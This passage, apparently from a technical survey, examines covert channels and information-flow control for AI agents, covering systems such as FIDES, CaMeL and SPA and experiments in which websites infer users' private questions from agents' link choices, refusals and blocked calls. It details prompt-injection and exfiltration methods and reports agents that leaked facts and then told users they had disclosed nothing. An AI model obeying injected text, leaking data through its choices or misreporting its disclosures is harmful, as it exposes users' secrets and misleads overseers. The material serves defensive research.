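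Removing the list command would still leave a timing channel. A cached package installs faster than one the machine has to download, and an agent with a clock can measure the difference. B's own test puts the package into the cache, so B can read each signal only once before someone clears it. Separate caches for the two agents would close both channels, but the machine would have to download some packages twice. Kemmerer also used the matrix to find a timing channel by adding the system clock as a row, although *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, describes the matrix as a method for storage channels only.

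The matrix has to include indirect references. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Another operation that reads this list might reveal something about the passwords, so the analyst adds an R for it in the password row. The analyst repeats this step until there are no more indirect references to add. The analyst can then discard candidate channels that give the receiver no new information, connect a program only to itself, or duplicate a permitted route.

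Kemmerer did not claim that his method finds every channel, and a matrix built from a written description can miss details that appear only in the code. The problem is probably worse for agents that write and run their own programs, because nobody can list in advance every operation they might combine.

### How slow is slow enough

An analyst can estimate a channel's speed by dividing the bits per symbol by the average time per symbol. Putting more bits in each symbol can raise the speed, but it can also make each symbol take longer to send. Kemmerer considered a sender that encodes a message in how many microseconds it occupies the processor, on a machine that takes a millisecond to switch between programs. Sending one bit at a time yields 998 bits per second. Sending eight at a time yields 6,369, but with 14 at a time the longer delays cut the rate to 805.

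The Defense Department adopted its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* as a standard in December 1985. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, sets out three thresholds:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counts as high-bandwidth. Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and it seemed inappropriate to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as a common device produced output.
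- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above one bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

The guideline did not require removing every faster channel, because slowing channels also slows legitimate work. Real channels had rates above and below these thresholds. Gligor calculated maximum rates of 47.6 and 0.51 bits per second for two channels in Secure Xenix, a security-hardened operating system. Channels found with Kemmerer's method in a network system had a typical rate of 20 bits per second and a worst case of 5,000, before allowing for noise.

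Gligor objected that no specific policy justified the thresholds, and that a sensible limit depends on the secret. He imagined a collection of 10,000 satellite images of crops. A channel carrying 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the guideline's "high" rate, would leak less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour, which he considered negligible. But a channel carrying 0.1 bits per second could leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. If the key stayed in use for eight hours, he thought 0.002 bits per second a more appropriate limit. At 0.1 bits per second, a rate that needs no audit under the guideline, the four-bit diagnosis would leak in 40 seconds.

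Even a capacity of zero does not guarantee safety. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel whose first bit takes one tick, the second two ticks, the third four, and so on. Its long-run rate tends to zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 ticks. They therefore propose supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which considers the message's length and how accurately it must arrive. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* similarly separates systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that only a sustained, high-rate leak would compromise.

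For a short secret, then, a designer has to limit the total number of bits that can escape while the secret still matters.

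## Tracking labels through AI agents

Labels are hard to track through a language model because nobody can directly see which parts of its input led to an output. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that any input token may influence any output token. If the assistant has read a medical letter, a weather report and a shopping list, its next tool call may depend on all three, even if the task required only the weather report.

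The safe rule is to label every output with the join of the labels on everything in the model's input. Costa and colleagues use confidentiality labels that list who may read a piece of data, so the join keeps only the people on every list. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read what the model writes after seeing both. Each restriction applies for the rest of the conversation, and after the model has read enough documents, only the user may be left on the list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this agent version of label creep as an open research problem, because developers currently have no dependable alternative to combining all the input labels.

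Costa and colleagues tested label tracking on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in simulated applications. Even without attacks, adding labels and policy checks to a basic GPT-4o agent reduced its completion rate from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks and from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of agent systems and found that their size and tool allocation strongly affect how labels spread. Better structure reduced the loss of usefulness but could not fully prevent it.

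### How FIDES keeps restricted data away from the model

FIDES gives each piece of data a confidentiality label and an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. Tools label what they return, field by field where possible, so an email can have a trusted sender address and an untrusted body.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the conversation so far. If a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents after the model has chosen the call. If a user asks the model to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can do so without reading them, so an instruction hidden in one cannot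 change the recipient.

Other tasks require reading the emails. To get a summary, the planner (the part of the agent that chooses the next step) can send the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The summary goes into a new variable with the appropriate label. The planner can also open a variable itself, but this makes the conversation's label more restrictive for the rest of the task.

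Constrained inspection is a compromise in which the planner has the isolated model give an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no or one item from a list, and opens only that answer. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the three emails proposes a meeting. The planner has the isolated model check for a proposal and opens the answer, "yes". It then has the isolated model extract the details and passes them to the calendar unopened, so the emails' author has influenced the plan by one bit.

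FIDES records the answer's type in its label and ranks yes-or-no answers lowest, then lists of options, then free text. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer where it would refuse a paragraph. But the labels don't count answers, because joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. The conversation's label is therefore the same after four such answers as after one, although four are enough to identify one of 16 diagnoses. Limiting the total would need a separate counter.

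Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- Under the trusted-action rule, a consequential call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and the arguments are trusted.
- Under the permitted-flow rule, a call may send data only to people whom the data's label lists as readers.

A developer can enforce both rules. If only the first applies to outgoing messages, the agent may release private data but untrusted text cannot have caused the release, which is a form of robust declassification. If only the second applies, an injection can influence a message but cannot make the agent send data to a forbidden reader.

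### What the guarantee leaves out

The confidentiality guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ be the data at the start of a run, and let *g* be the combined effect on the data of the steps that the run took. Explicit secrecy requires that

> for all *d*₂ with *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂: *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

where =ₗ again means agreement on everything public. Noninterference would run the agent afresh on *d*₂ and let it choose different steps. Explicit secrecy keeps the steps fixed and asks only whether they would have the same public effect on different secrets.

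The assistant's page visit passes this test. If the assistant fetched the third health page, that fetch looks the same from outside whatever the diagnosis. It does not matter for the test that another diagnosis would have led the assistant to the first page. Costa and colleagues say that the guarantee does not cover what an observer infers from the choice or order of the agent's tool calls. Their model also leaves out timing and the length of network packets, and it treats the language model as deterministic.

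They chose the weaker property because noninterference would, in effect, forbid publicly visible calls after the agent had read a secret. Their classification of tasks shows how much that would rule out. They call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final answer is right for all possible data, as with the calendar entry that the user wants only if there is a meeting. When the calls themselves have to differ, the task requires an implicit flow. If the data is secret and outsiders can see the calls, the agent can't complete such a task without leaking something, however it tracks labels. About 5% of the benchmark's workspace tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

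FIDES can be stricter than its guarantee requires. Once the planner has read the medical letter, every argument it writes inherits the letter's label, including the address of a public web page, so the permitted-flow rule would block the visit. But the visit would go ahead if the letter counts as trusted and the policy accepts a trusted action in place of a permitted flow, or if the policy lets the planner use an answer about the letter chosen from four options. How much FIDES protects the diagnosis therefore depends on the policy, and FIDES made almost no difference in the link-following test by Liang and colleagues.

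A stronger guarantee is possible for agents written as programs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for such agents, in which labels follow control flow as well as data. It guarantees a probabilistic form of noninterference, which allows for the model's random choices. The guarantee is termination-insensitive, so it does not cover leaks through whether a run finishes. According to the paper, ignoring control flow would need only a small change to one rule, but the resulting property is weakest where programs can easily turn data into control.

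### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with an attacker who knows the agent's tools and plants instructions in the data they return. The table gives the number of successful injections in the attacked runs and the percentage of tasks completed in separate runs without attacks.

| GPT-4o agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
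| Basic | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks account for the zero successful attacks, since the basic agent also reaches zero with them. Hiding data in variables mainly helps the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise prevent. With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent, and 16 more when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues ruled them out by hand. In such cases the benchmark counted a blocked call, an action that the policy allowed, or a change to some text that did not affect the agent's plan.

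Many of the remaining failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or made an unnecessary call that lowered the conversation's integrity.

These results are much more informative about injection than about secrecy. The tested version hid only untrusted data, whether or not it was confidential, and did not enforce fixed answer types. The benchmark also does not measure what an observer could infer from the agent's choices.

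### Writing the whole plan first

FIDES consults its planner again after each tool result, so anything the planner has opened can affect the next step. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from results completely. As Girrens and Wang explain in *SPA* (2026), one model translates the user's request into a program and never sees the values the program produces. An isolated model interprets untrusted text for the program but cannot change the program itself. Each value carries a record, called a capability, of where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, CaMeL checks these records against rules written for that tool, such as requiring an account number to come from a trusted source.

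Tool-specific rules can express more than a comparison of labels, but Girrens and Wang note that the protection then depends on somebody writing each rule correctly. CaMeL is also less flexible than FIDES. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on tool results, whereas FIDES can open a variable and change its plan.

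Fixing the program in advance does not stop implicit flows, because a fixed program can still contain branches and loops. Consider this plan:

```
visits = appointments listed in the medical letter
for each visit in visits
    fetch the clinic's public opening hours
```

Every request is identical and contains nothing from the letter, but the clinic's website can learn the number of appointments by counting the requests. An error can also leak information, because if the first step fails when the letter lists no appointments, the program stops and later requests never arrive. If the program analyses each appointment between two fixed requests, a longer list produces a longer gap between them. Capabilities attached to the data in a request do not reveal any of these leaks.

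SPA handles the loop by giving the plan a program-counter label. Its planner writes the whole plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Before any tool runs, a checker gives the steps in each branch the label of the condition, and the steps in each loop the label of the list. The checker would reject the plan above if the website may receive only public information. This design avoids two problems that run-time trackers have with ordinary programs. The checker examines both branches, and a variable created inside a branch disappears when the branch ends, so a skipped branch cannot leave a secret under a public label. Because the check happens before the tools run, a rejection cannot reveal anything those tools would have read.

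Errors and timing can still leak information. SPA ends the query if a tool fails or returns data in the wrong format. If this happens only for certain secrets, a later public request will never be sent, which is a progress leak. SPA also lets the isolated model work through a secret list of any length, since that model has no outside effects, but a longer list may delay the next public request.

Girrens and Wang ran SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano. Without label checks, it completed 53.0% of tasks and 0.4% of attacks succeeded, four out of 949. With the checks, no attack succeeded, but completion fell to 29.0%. The checker rejected about 53% of runs, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the checks cut completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from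 0.3% to 0.2%. (A passage elsewhere in *SPA* credits the checks with cutting attack success by 25–35 percentage points in three of the four environments, which is impossible from a starting rate of 0.4%.)

Planning first therefore stopped most of these attacks, and the labels stopped the last few but had a serious drawback. Girrens and Wang found that a condition controlled a later action in only 9 of the 97 tasks, so the benchmark barely tests the program-counter label. They also argue that systems like FIDES leave later decisions exposed to untrusted content because the planner keeps seeing tool outputs. This is true of the planning, but according to Costa and colleagues, the planner also can't make calls that require a trusted context once it has opened untrusted content.

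### Estimating which inputs mattered

Another way to reduce label creep is to drop the labels of inputs that did not affect the output, as Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues proposed in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. According to Costa and colleagues, the method finds a subset of the messages that is enough to produce a comparable response, then regenerates the response from that subset alone. In more than 85% of cases, it improved on a baseline that asked the model to predict the right label, but this figure does not measure how often its labels were correct.

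Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, object that searching for the right subset requires many additional model calls, which they estimate at 16 to 64 for a typical set of four to six security levels. They also consider the method inapplicable to tool-calling because it labels only the response, although Siddiqui and colleagues report results in an agent setting. RTBAS picks the relevant parts of the conversation in one pass, using either a second model or a small network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. It masks the rest before the agent acts, and asks the user to confirm any call that its policy does not allow. On AgentDojo, it stopped all attacks that violated the policy and reduced task completion under attack by about 2%.

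Masking is safer than deleting a label, because the agent cannot use text it does not receive. But a selector has to read the text to decide whether it is relevant, and that decision can depend on a secret. If the selector keeps the medical letter only when the condition is serious, the next call has a secret label in serious cases and a public one in mild cases. An observer who can see whether the call goes through then learns something about the condition. Run-time trackers have the same weakness when a program's labels depend on secret data.

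Štorek and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of influence with a quantity. Their method, GIF, makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and estimates how much information about those changes is visible in the next token. It approximates the model near the given prompt by a channel with random noise, whose mutual information is

> *I* = ½ log det(*I*ₛ + *τAA*ᵀ)

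*A* describes how strongly each change to the passage moves the output, *τ* is the size of the changes, and *I*ₛ is the identity matrix. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000. Of the flow into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the injected passage, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest.

A computer-checked proof shows that, under some conditions on the model's smoothness, GIF does not underestimate the flow from small enough changes. Replacing one diagnosis with another is too large a change for the proof to cover, so a low score does not guarantee that the choice of web page reveals little about the diagnosis, and the 82 bits do not measure how much an outsider learns. GIF detected nearly all the injections and privacy leaks in three benchmarks. Combined with a small judge model, it matched or beat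 GPT-5.5 working alone, at up to 81 times lower token cost.

*Sightline* (2026) measures how much label creep such estimates can remove. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the estimates removed 50.0% of the labels that the safe rule attaches unnecessarily, but missed necessary labels in 3.9% of episodes. Under a policy like FIDES's, none of 34 attack calls got through. These results are encouraging for defending against injection, but the estimates don't give the same kind of assurance as a rule that never drops a label.

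The FlowSeal system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the cautious labels and uses a model only for the final check. The labels determine which private records could have contributed to an outgoing text, and the model compares the text with those records. It looks for paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references, and answers only "safe" or "blocked", since an explanation might also leak information. The comparison provides much less evidence of a leak when the agent requests a public page that contains no trace of a record.

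### Auditing a run afterwards

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and Tang present in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), looks for such influence after a run has finished. Suppose an agent reads an untrusted source and later calls a sensitive tool. Under NeuroTaint's definition, the source has implicit control influence over the call if none of its content appears there, even paraphrased, but replacing the source with neutral content would have changed or prevented the call.

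The audit first looks for explicit copying. It adds a unique marker to source text and searches for it in later calls, then looks for shared strings and similar meaning, both across the whole source and in smaller pieces. Comparing meanings catches many paraphrases that a string search would miss. If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint gives a judge model the original history and a version with the source neutralised, and has it predict whether the agent would still have made the call. This prediction isn't tested by rerunning the agent, and it shows only whether the source influenced the call. A medical letter that always prompts a visit to the same page would count as an influence, although the visit reveals nothing about the diagnosis.

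Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow from source to tool. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928 (F1 combines precision and completeness). Cai and colleagues' version of FIDES scored 0.522. On the 40 scenarios that needed the counterfactual test, NeuroTaint found 37 flows and FIDES found 17. The systems scored about the same on two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions rather than flows.

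The comparison with FIDES is weaker than it looks, because Cai and colleagues treat FIDES as a detector that searches for known paths from sources to sensitive tools. They say that it misses a poisoned search result that makes an agent send data to an attacker. By Costa and colleagues' description, FIDES would either hide the search result from the planner or label every later decision untrusted, and the trusted-action rule would then block the sending. FIDES does not need to establish whether the search result caused the call. The FIDES baseline also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, missing all 40 flows there, which does not fit a system that marks everything after an untrusted input. TaintBench shows that NeuroTaint can distinguish inputs that influenced an action from those that only could have, which FIDES does not attempt. But NeuroTaint cannot prevent a leak, because it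 examines the log afterwards.

### Asking the user less often

When the labels do not permit a call, an agent can ask the user for approval. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, is designed to ask rarely. It gives the planner the labels and policies, and requires the planner to justify opening a variable first. It can also ask the user to endorse data (declare it trusted) instead of approving each action that follows. For example, if an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten tool calls.

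Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label tracking. Those comparisons tested secured agents working without any help against unsecured agents that, in real products, would ask for approval before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues measure the share of tasks an agent completes without asking, and the total number of times it would have to ask during the tasks it completes.

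| AgentDojo, o3-mini | Tasks completed without asking | Requests to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

The last figure follows from the reported 2.9-fold reduction relative to the basic agent. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES was larger (19.2 requests against 36.8), but the total counts only completed tasks, and PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark of browser agents facing injections on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, PRUDENTIA needed no requests and no attack diverted it, while attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. The user's tasks on WASP only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so PRUDENTIA never had to read the untrusted text.

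No people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the questions and assumed that a user would approve them in successful runs, so the results do not show whether real users would notice a bad request. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data if either the context is trusted or the recipients may read the data, so endorsing a malicious email by mistake could also allow the tool to send private data to unauthorized recipients. They deliberately left out the equivalent option for secrets, a blanket permission to declassify, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

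### What has reached products

Microsoft's article *Information-flow control* describes several early implementations. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental setting that keeps a label for the conversation and checks it before certain tool calls. The setting covers only selected tools from GitHub's server. If the user turns on labeling, that server can label data from public repositories as public and untrusted, and data from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both cannot post publicly without review. This blocks a known attack in which a public bug report contains instructions for the agent to copy material from a private repository.

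Microsoft has also added a security module to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The module hides untrusted content in variables, provides an isolated model for querying them, and either blocks calls that violate a policy or asks the user whether to allow them. Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that adds labels for tools that do not supply them. Developers have to write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy.

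Costa and colleagues' guarantee does not cover information leaked through the agent's choices, so it is weaker than the article's claim that sending data only to destinations its label permits "closes off data exfiltration". The example policy for posting to a Teams channel also allows any message from a trusted context without checking who may read it. This is a sensible defence against injection, but it relies on the model to make good decisions when it is not under attack.

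## Experiments on what an agent's choices and refusals reveal

An agent's page visit can reveal something to a health website's operator even if the site does nothing to prompt it. Liang and colleagues built a website designed to draw out private information by offering the agent one set of links after another. That information is either the user's question or a profile of the user pieced together from several questions.

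### Six signals a website can read

The attacker controls one website and sees only the requests that reach it. He can also put a link on a page that the agent will read during its task. He doesn't know the user's question or the page's topic, and he can't tap the network or change the agent or its model.

Liang and colleagues first compared six signals. In each trial, the website described four resources, only one of which matched what the agent needed at that point, and the attacker tried to infer which one.

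| Signal | Theoretical capacity | Trials that produced a signal | Signals decoded correctly | Bits per decoded probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a request | 1 bit per round, two rounds | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.35 |
| Choice of link | 2 bits | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.57 |
| Number of requests | 2 bits | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.75 |
| Order of three requests | 2.58 bits | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.59 |
| Timing | 2 bits | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.37 |
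| Size of the download | 2 bits | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.45 |

The last column applies the formula for the symmetric channel to the measured accuracies. The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, but Liang and colleagues do not report whether they were.

Choice works best because the agent only has to open the page it needs, while other signals depend on how it fetches pages. The size signal, for example, requires an agent to download just one section of a file, but many downloads fetch the whole file. All these trials used the same question about influenza in children, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

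A choice took 6.4 seconds. If two consecutive choices were each as reliable as the one tested, the attacker would correctly identify which of 16 diagnoses a patient had 88% of the time, in about 13 seconds.

Offering more links at once does not help the attacker. With 16 clearly different options instead of four, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 50%, which is worth about 1.05 bits, less than the four-way choice. When the options overlapped in meaning, accuracy fell from 62% to 13%. (An attacker who decodes a near neighbour of the right option still learns the general topic, so 13% understates this leak.)

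Asking in stages, from broad topics to narrow ones, works better than offering a single large menu. After four levels, the staged approach identified the target 49% of the time, compared with 14% for the single menu. The figure would have been 77% if every level had been as easy as the first, so fine distinctions are evidently harder to read than broad ones.

### Recovering questions and profiles

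The full attack queries the agent in stages, saves the information it has gathered in case the agent leaves and returns, and uses a language model to write the question that best fits the agent's choices. Liang and colleagues tested it on two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenHands, and two research agents, IterResearch and Open Deep Research. Each ran with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents worked on 500 questions from StackExchange and 378 turns of dialogue involving 26 personas with known profiles.

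The researchers scored each reconstructed question by comparing its concepts with the main concepts in the real one, giving half credit for near matches. The average F1 was 0.89 for the forum questions, 0.79 for the questions in the dialogues, and 0.80 for profiles, which cover facts such as location and employment. The attack needed about six probes per question.

These averages exclude runs in which the attacker obtained no readable series of choices (6% of runs on the forum questions and 17% on the dialogues). When Liang and colleagues counted those failures as zero for Codex with GPT-5.5, the scores were 0.81 for the forum questions and 0.80 for the dialogues.

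Two controls on the same agent and model show that the reconstruction depends on the agent's choices, not just on how well the language model writing it can guess what people ask. When the researchers replaced each of the agent's choices with a random one, the scores fell to 0.10 and 0.09. When they gave the model general information about the subject area but none of the agent's choices, it scored 0.13 and 0.12.

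Recovery varied by subject. The score was 0.93 for forum questions about finance and work and 0.63 for those about technology. In the dialogues, it was 0.89 for health and 0.44 for household matters. Liang and colleagues suggest that some subjects divide more cleanly into distinct options.

Injected text that told the agents outright to send private data succeeded in 0.38% of trials, although only a complete, word-for-word copy counted as success. A user would probably not notice the link-following attack from the agents' answers. These covered 87% of the concepts in reference answers, compared with 93% in undisturbed runs, and were typically 1.3 times as long.

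The experiment gave the attacker a large advantage. The researchers ran the agents beforehand to see which pages they visited early, then added the link to 2,600 of those pages in a stored copy of the web. A real attacker would have to get a link onto pages that their targets happen to read. The scores therefore measure how much an agent reveals after it encounters such a link, and give little indication of how often it would encounter one.

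### Would a stricter policy have stopped it?

FIDES lowered the scores by no more than 0.03, but the scores exclude failed runs, so they could stay the same even if a defence blocked most attacks. The share of runs with a readable series of choices is a better test, and FIDES lowered it only slightly, from 94% to 92% on the forum questions and from 83% to 77% on the dialogues.

This is surprising given how Liang and colleagues configured FIDES. They labelled the user's question and private context confidential and web content untrusted, and checked outgoing calls against those labels. The permitted-flow rule would then have blocked both the agent's first web search and the visit to the attacker's site.

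The agents kept searching, so the policy in force must have been looser than a strict configuration. Liang and colleagues list the labels but not the rule that let the requests through, so their test doesn't show how a strict one would affect the rest of the agents' work.

Under this rule, an agent researching a confidential question on the web could not search at all without the user's approval. Costa and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the user's messages as public by default. The agent can then search freely, but if a website works out the question, this does not violate the policy, because the question was never labeled secret.

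*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an idea of the drawbacks for a wider mix of tasks. It applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, without the FIDES planner that hides data in variables, and compared this policy with one that checks where each argument of a tool call came from. All the agents in the table also used a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

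| Policy | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Checks on the origin of arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The FIDES policy combines rules about trust with rules about secrecy, so the secrecy rules alone don't account for the drop in completed tasks. Still, the table suggests why a developer might pick a looser policy. The one that checks arguments stopped nearly as many injections as FIDES and let the agent finish almost twice as many tasks.

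A cap on the number of links an agent may follow on an unfamiliar site would be less disruptive, but it would offer limited protection. On the forum questions, the attack recovered 54% of the true concepts at the first level alone, compared with 76% after five levels.

### Fetching everything and choosing locally

Liang and colleagues propose a defence that applies Lampson's masking to web pages. When the agent reaches a page, the application downloads everything the page links to, regardless of what the user asked. The agent then chooses among the local copies.

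The application cannot keep downloading every linked page indefinitely. If each page has four links, downloading everything four levels deep takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 requests. So when the agent needs a page that is not stored locally, the application fetches it along with randomly chosen pages, in random order. These decoys hide the real request, but it is still among the requests sent.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
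|---|---|---|---|
| Forum questions, no defence | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Forum questions, with the defence | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Profiles, no defence | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Profiles, with the defence | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

Precision is the share of the attacker's conclusions that are true, and recall is the share of the true facts that he finds. The defence cut precision to about a third of its former value but barely changed recall on the questions. Recall on profiles rose, because the attacker now sees requests for nearly everything. His list then contains almost all the true facts and more than twice as many false ones.

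Whether the defence is good enough depends on what else the attacker knows. An advertiser with no other information would mostly be wrong about the user. An employer who can rule out the decoys, perhaps because they don't fit the user's age or job, would be left with the user's real interests. Unlike random decoys, real interests also tend to recur from one visit to the next. Liang and colleagues tested the defence against their original attack, and an attacker who looked for recurring topics might do better.

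The defence raised the number of pages fetched from 6.5 to 27.9 per forum question and from 5.9 to 26.4 per dialogue turn. Running time rose by about 30%, and token use by 10% to 30%. This overhead is modest compared with the loss of search under a policy that forbids it.

### Leaks without an attacker

The websites in *AgentTell* did nothing to extract information, and each offered a general option that revealed nothing. Shahriar and colleagues found that agents that had read the private fact chose this option in only 31.2% of sessions, compared with 87.2% for agents that had not read it.

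The agents that had read the fact picked the matching option in 61.1% of sessions and a wrong one in at most 7.7%. If a website had assumed that any specific option these agents picked was true of the user, it would have been right almost nine times in ten.

Many agents leaked the fact even though they had noted that it was private. In 18.1% of sessions, before reaching the second website, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned. It leaked the fact in 56.7% of those sessions anyway. In one of them, Claude noted that it was moving on without sharing the user's subscription plan, then opened the help guide for that plan. In 34.5% of all sessions with a leak, the agent told the user at the end that it had disclosed no personal information. An agent's assurance is therefore poor evidence that it leaked nothing, and anyone checking for leaks has to look at what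 it did.

The agents were much better at protecting some facts than others. Shahriar and colleagues scored each kind of fact by how much more often agents picked the matching option when they knew the fact than when they did not. The average difference was 83 percentage points for personal attributes, account settings and links to particular documents, but under 3 points for the identity of the user's bank or health provider. For example, most agents typed in health details by hand instead of importing records, which would have named the provider. The agents seem to avoid options that involve another account, but not a page for clinicians when the user is a clinician.

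Leaks were also more common when the agent had needed the fact for its earlier task (70.7 points, compared with 32.0 otherwise). The agent wrote the fact in its notes in 93.3% of sessions where the task required it and 25.5% of the others. Once the fact was in the notes, the agent leaked it more than 80% of the time in both cases. This suggests that agents should carry less from one task to the next, though Shahriar and colleagues did not test whether deleting the notes would help.

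*SPILLage* (2026) distinguishes what an agent types from how it clicks, filters and scrolls. An agent that scrolls through a section of party supplies for single mothers reveals something about its user without typing anything. Shahriar and colleagues cite a finding by Roh and others that web agents overshare about five times as much through actions as through typed text.

An agent can reveal facts through what it leaves unchanged. In an experiment in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, an outsider asked an agent to clean up a shared page that mixed true and invented records about a person. The agent deleted the invented records, leaving only the true ones. One defence instructed the agent to get consent before answering any request for information, but the agent did not treat the clean-up as such a request and revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items. FlowSeal, which compares every outgoing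 change with the protected records, cut this to 2.3%.

FlowSeal still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. But when the owner of the records was willing to share them, it delivered them in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences. Some of its protection may therefore come from a general tendency to withhold records.

### Refusals, blocks and errors

Each time the agent kept or deleted a record, it revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question that the outsider had chosen. A refusal that depends on a secret also reveals a yes-or-no answer. If someone can use earlier answers to choose questions that each halve the remaining candidates, 20 replies distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to single out one record in a million.

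Random errors in the replies slow the search but don't stop it. If one reply in ten is wrong, each reply carries about 0.53 bits, and the search takes about 38 questions with ideal coding. As with the PIN, restricting which questions are allowed is far more effective than adding errors.

Refusals can reveal which documents a system holds. Many assistants search a private collection and give the model the passages that seem relevant, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. *E-MIA* (2026) points out that a document's presence alone can be sensitive if the collection holds internal policies, business records or copyrighted works. Direct questions about whether the collection contains a document are conspicuous and more likely to be refused. The attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) instead asks questions that the document would answer, and counts replies such as "I don't know" as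 evidence that the document is missing.

A few ordinary replies can be enough to tell whether the assistant has the document. Suppose it answers such a question 90% of the time if it has the document and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Each answer then multiplies the odds that the document is present by 4.5. If the replies are independent, five answers in a row multiply the odds by about 1,845, which would raise an initial probability of 1% to about 95%. Developers usually want an assistant to admit when its documents don't contain the answer rather than make one up, but this honesty is what lets its replies reveal whether it has the document.

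Refusals can also reveal a system's rules. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that outsiders could approximate the hidden filtering rules of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 by observing how the systems responded.

A blocked tool call gives the agent information. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) describes an agent that tries to open a protected file. The system replies "permission denied" instead of "file not found", so the agent learns that the file exists and can mention this in a later email. By repeating such attempts, an agent can map what a system contains and protects. Chinaei also cites evidence that advanced agents can infer from blocked actions alone that they are being monitored.

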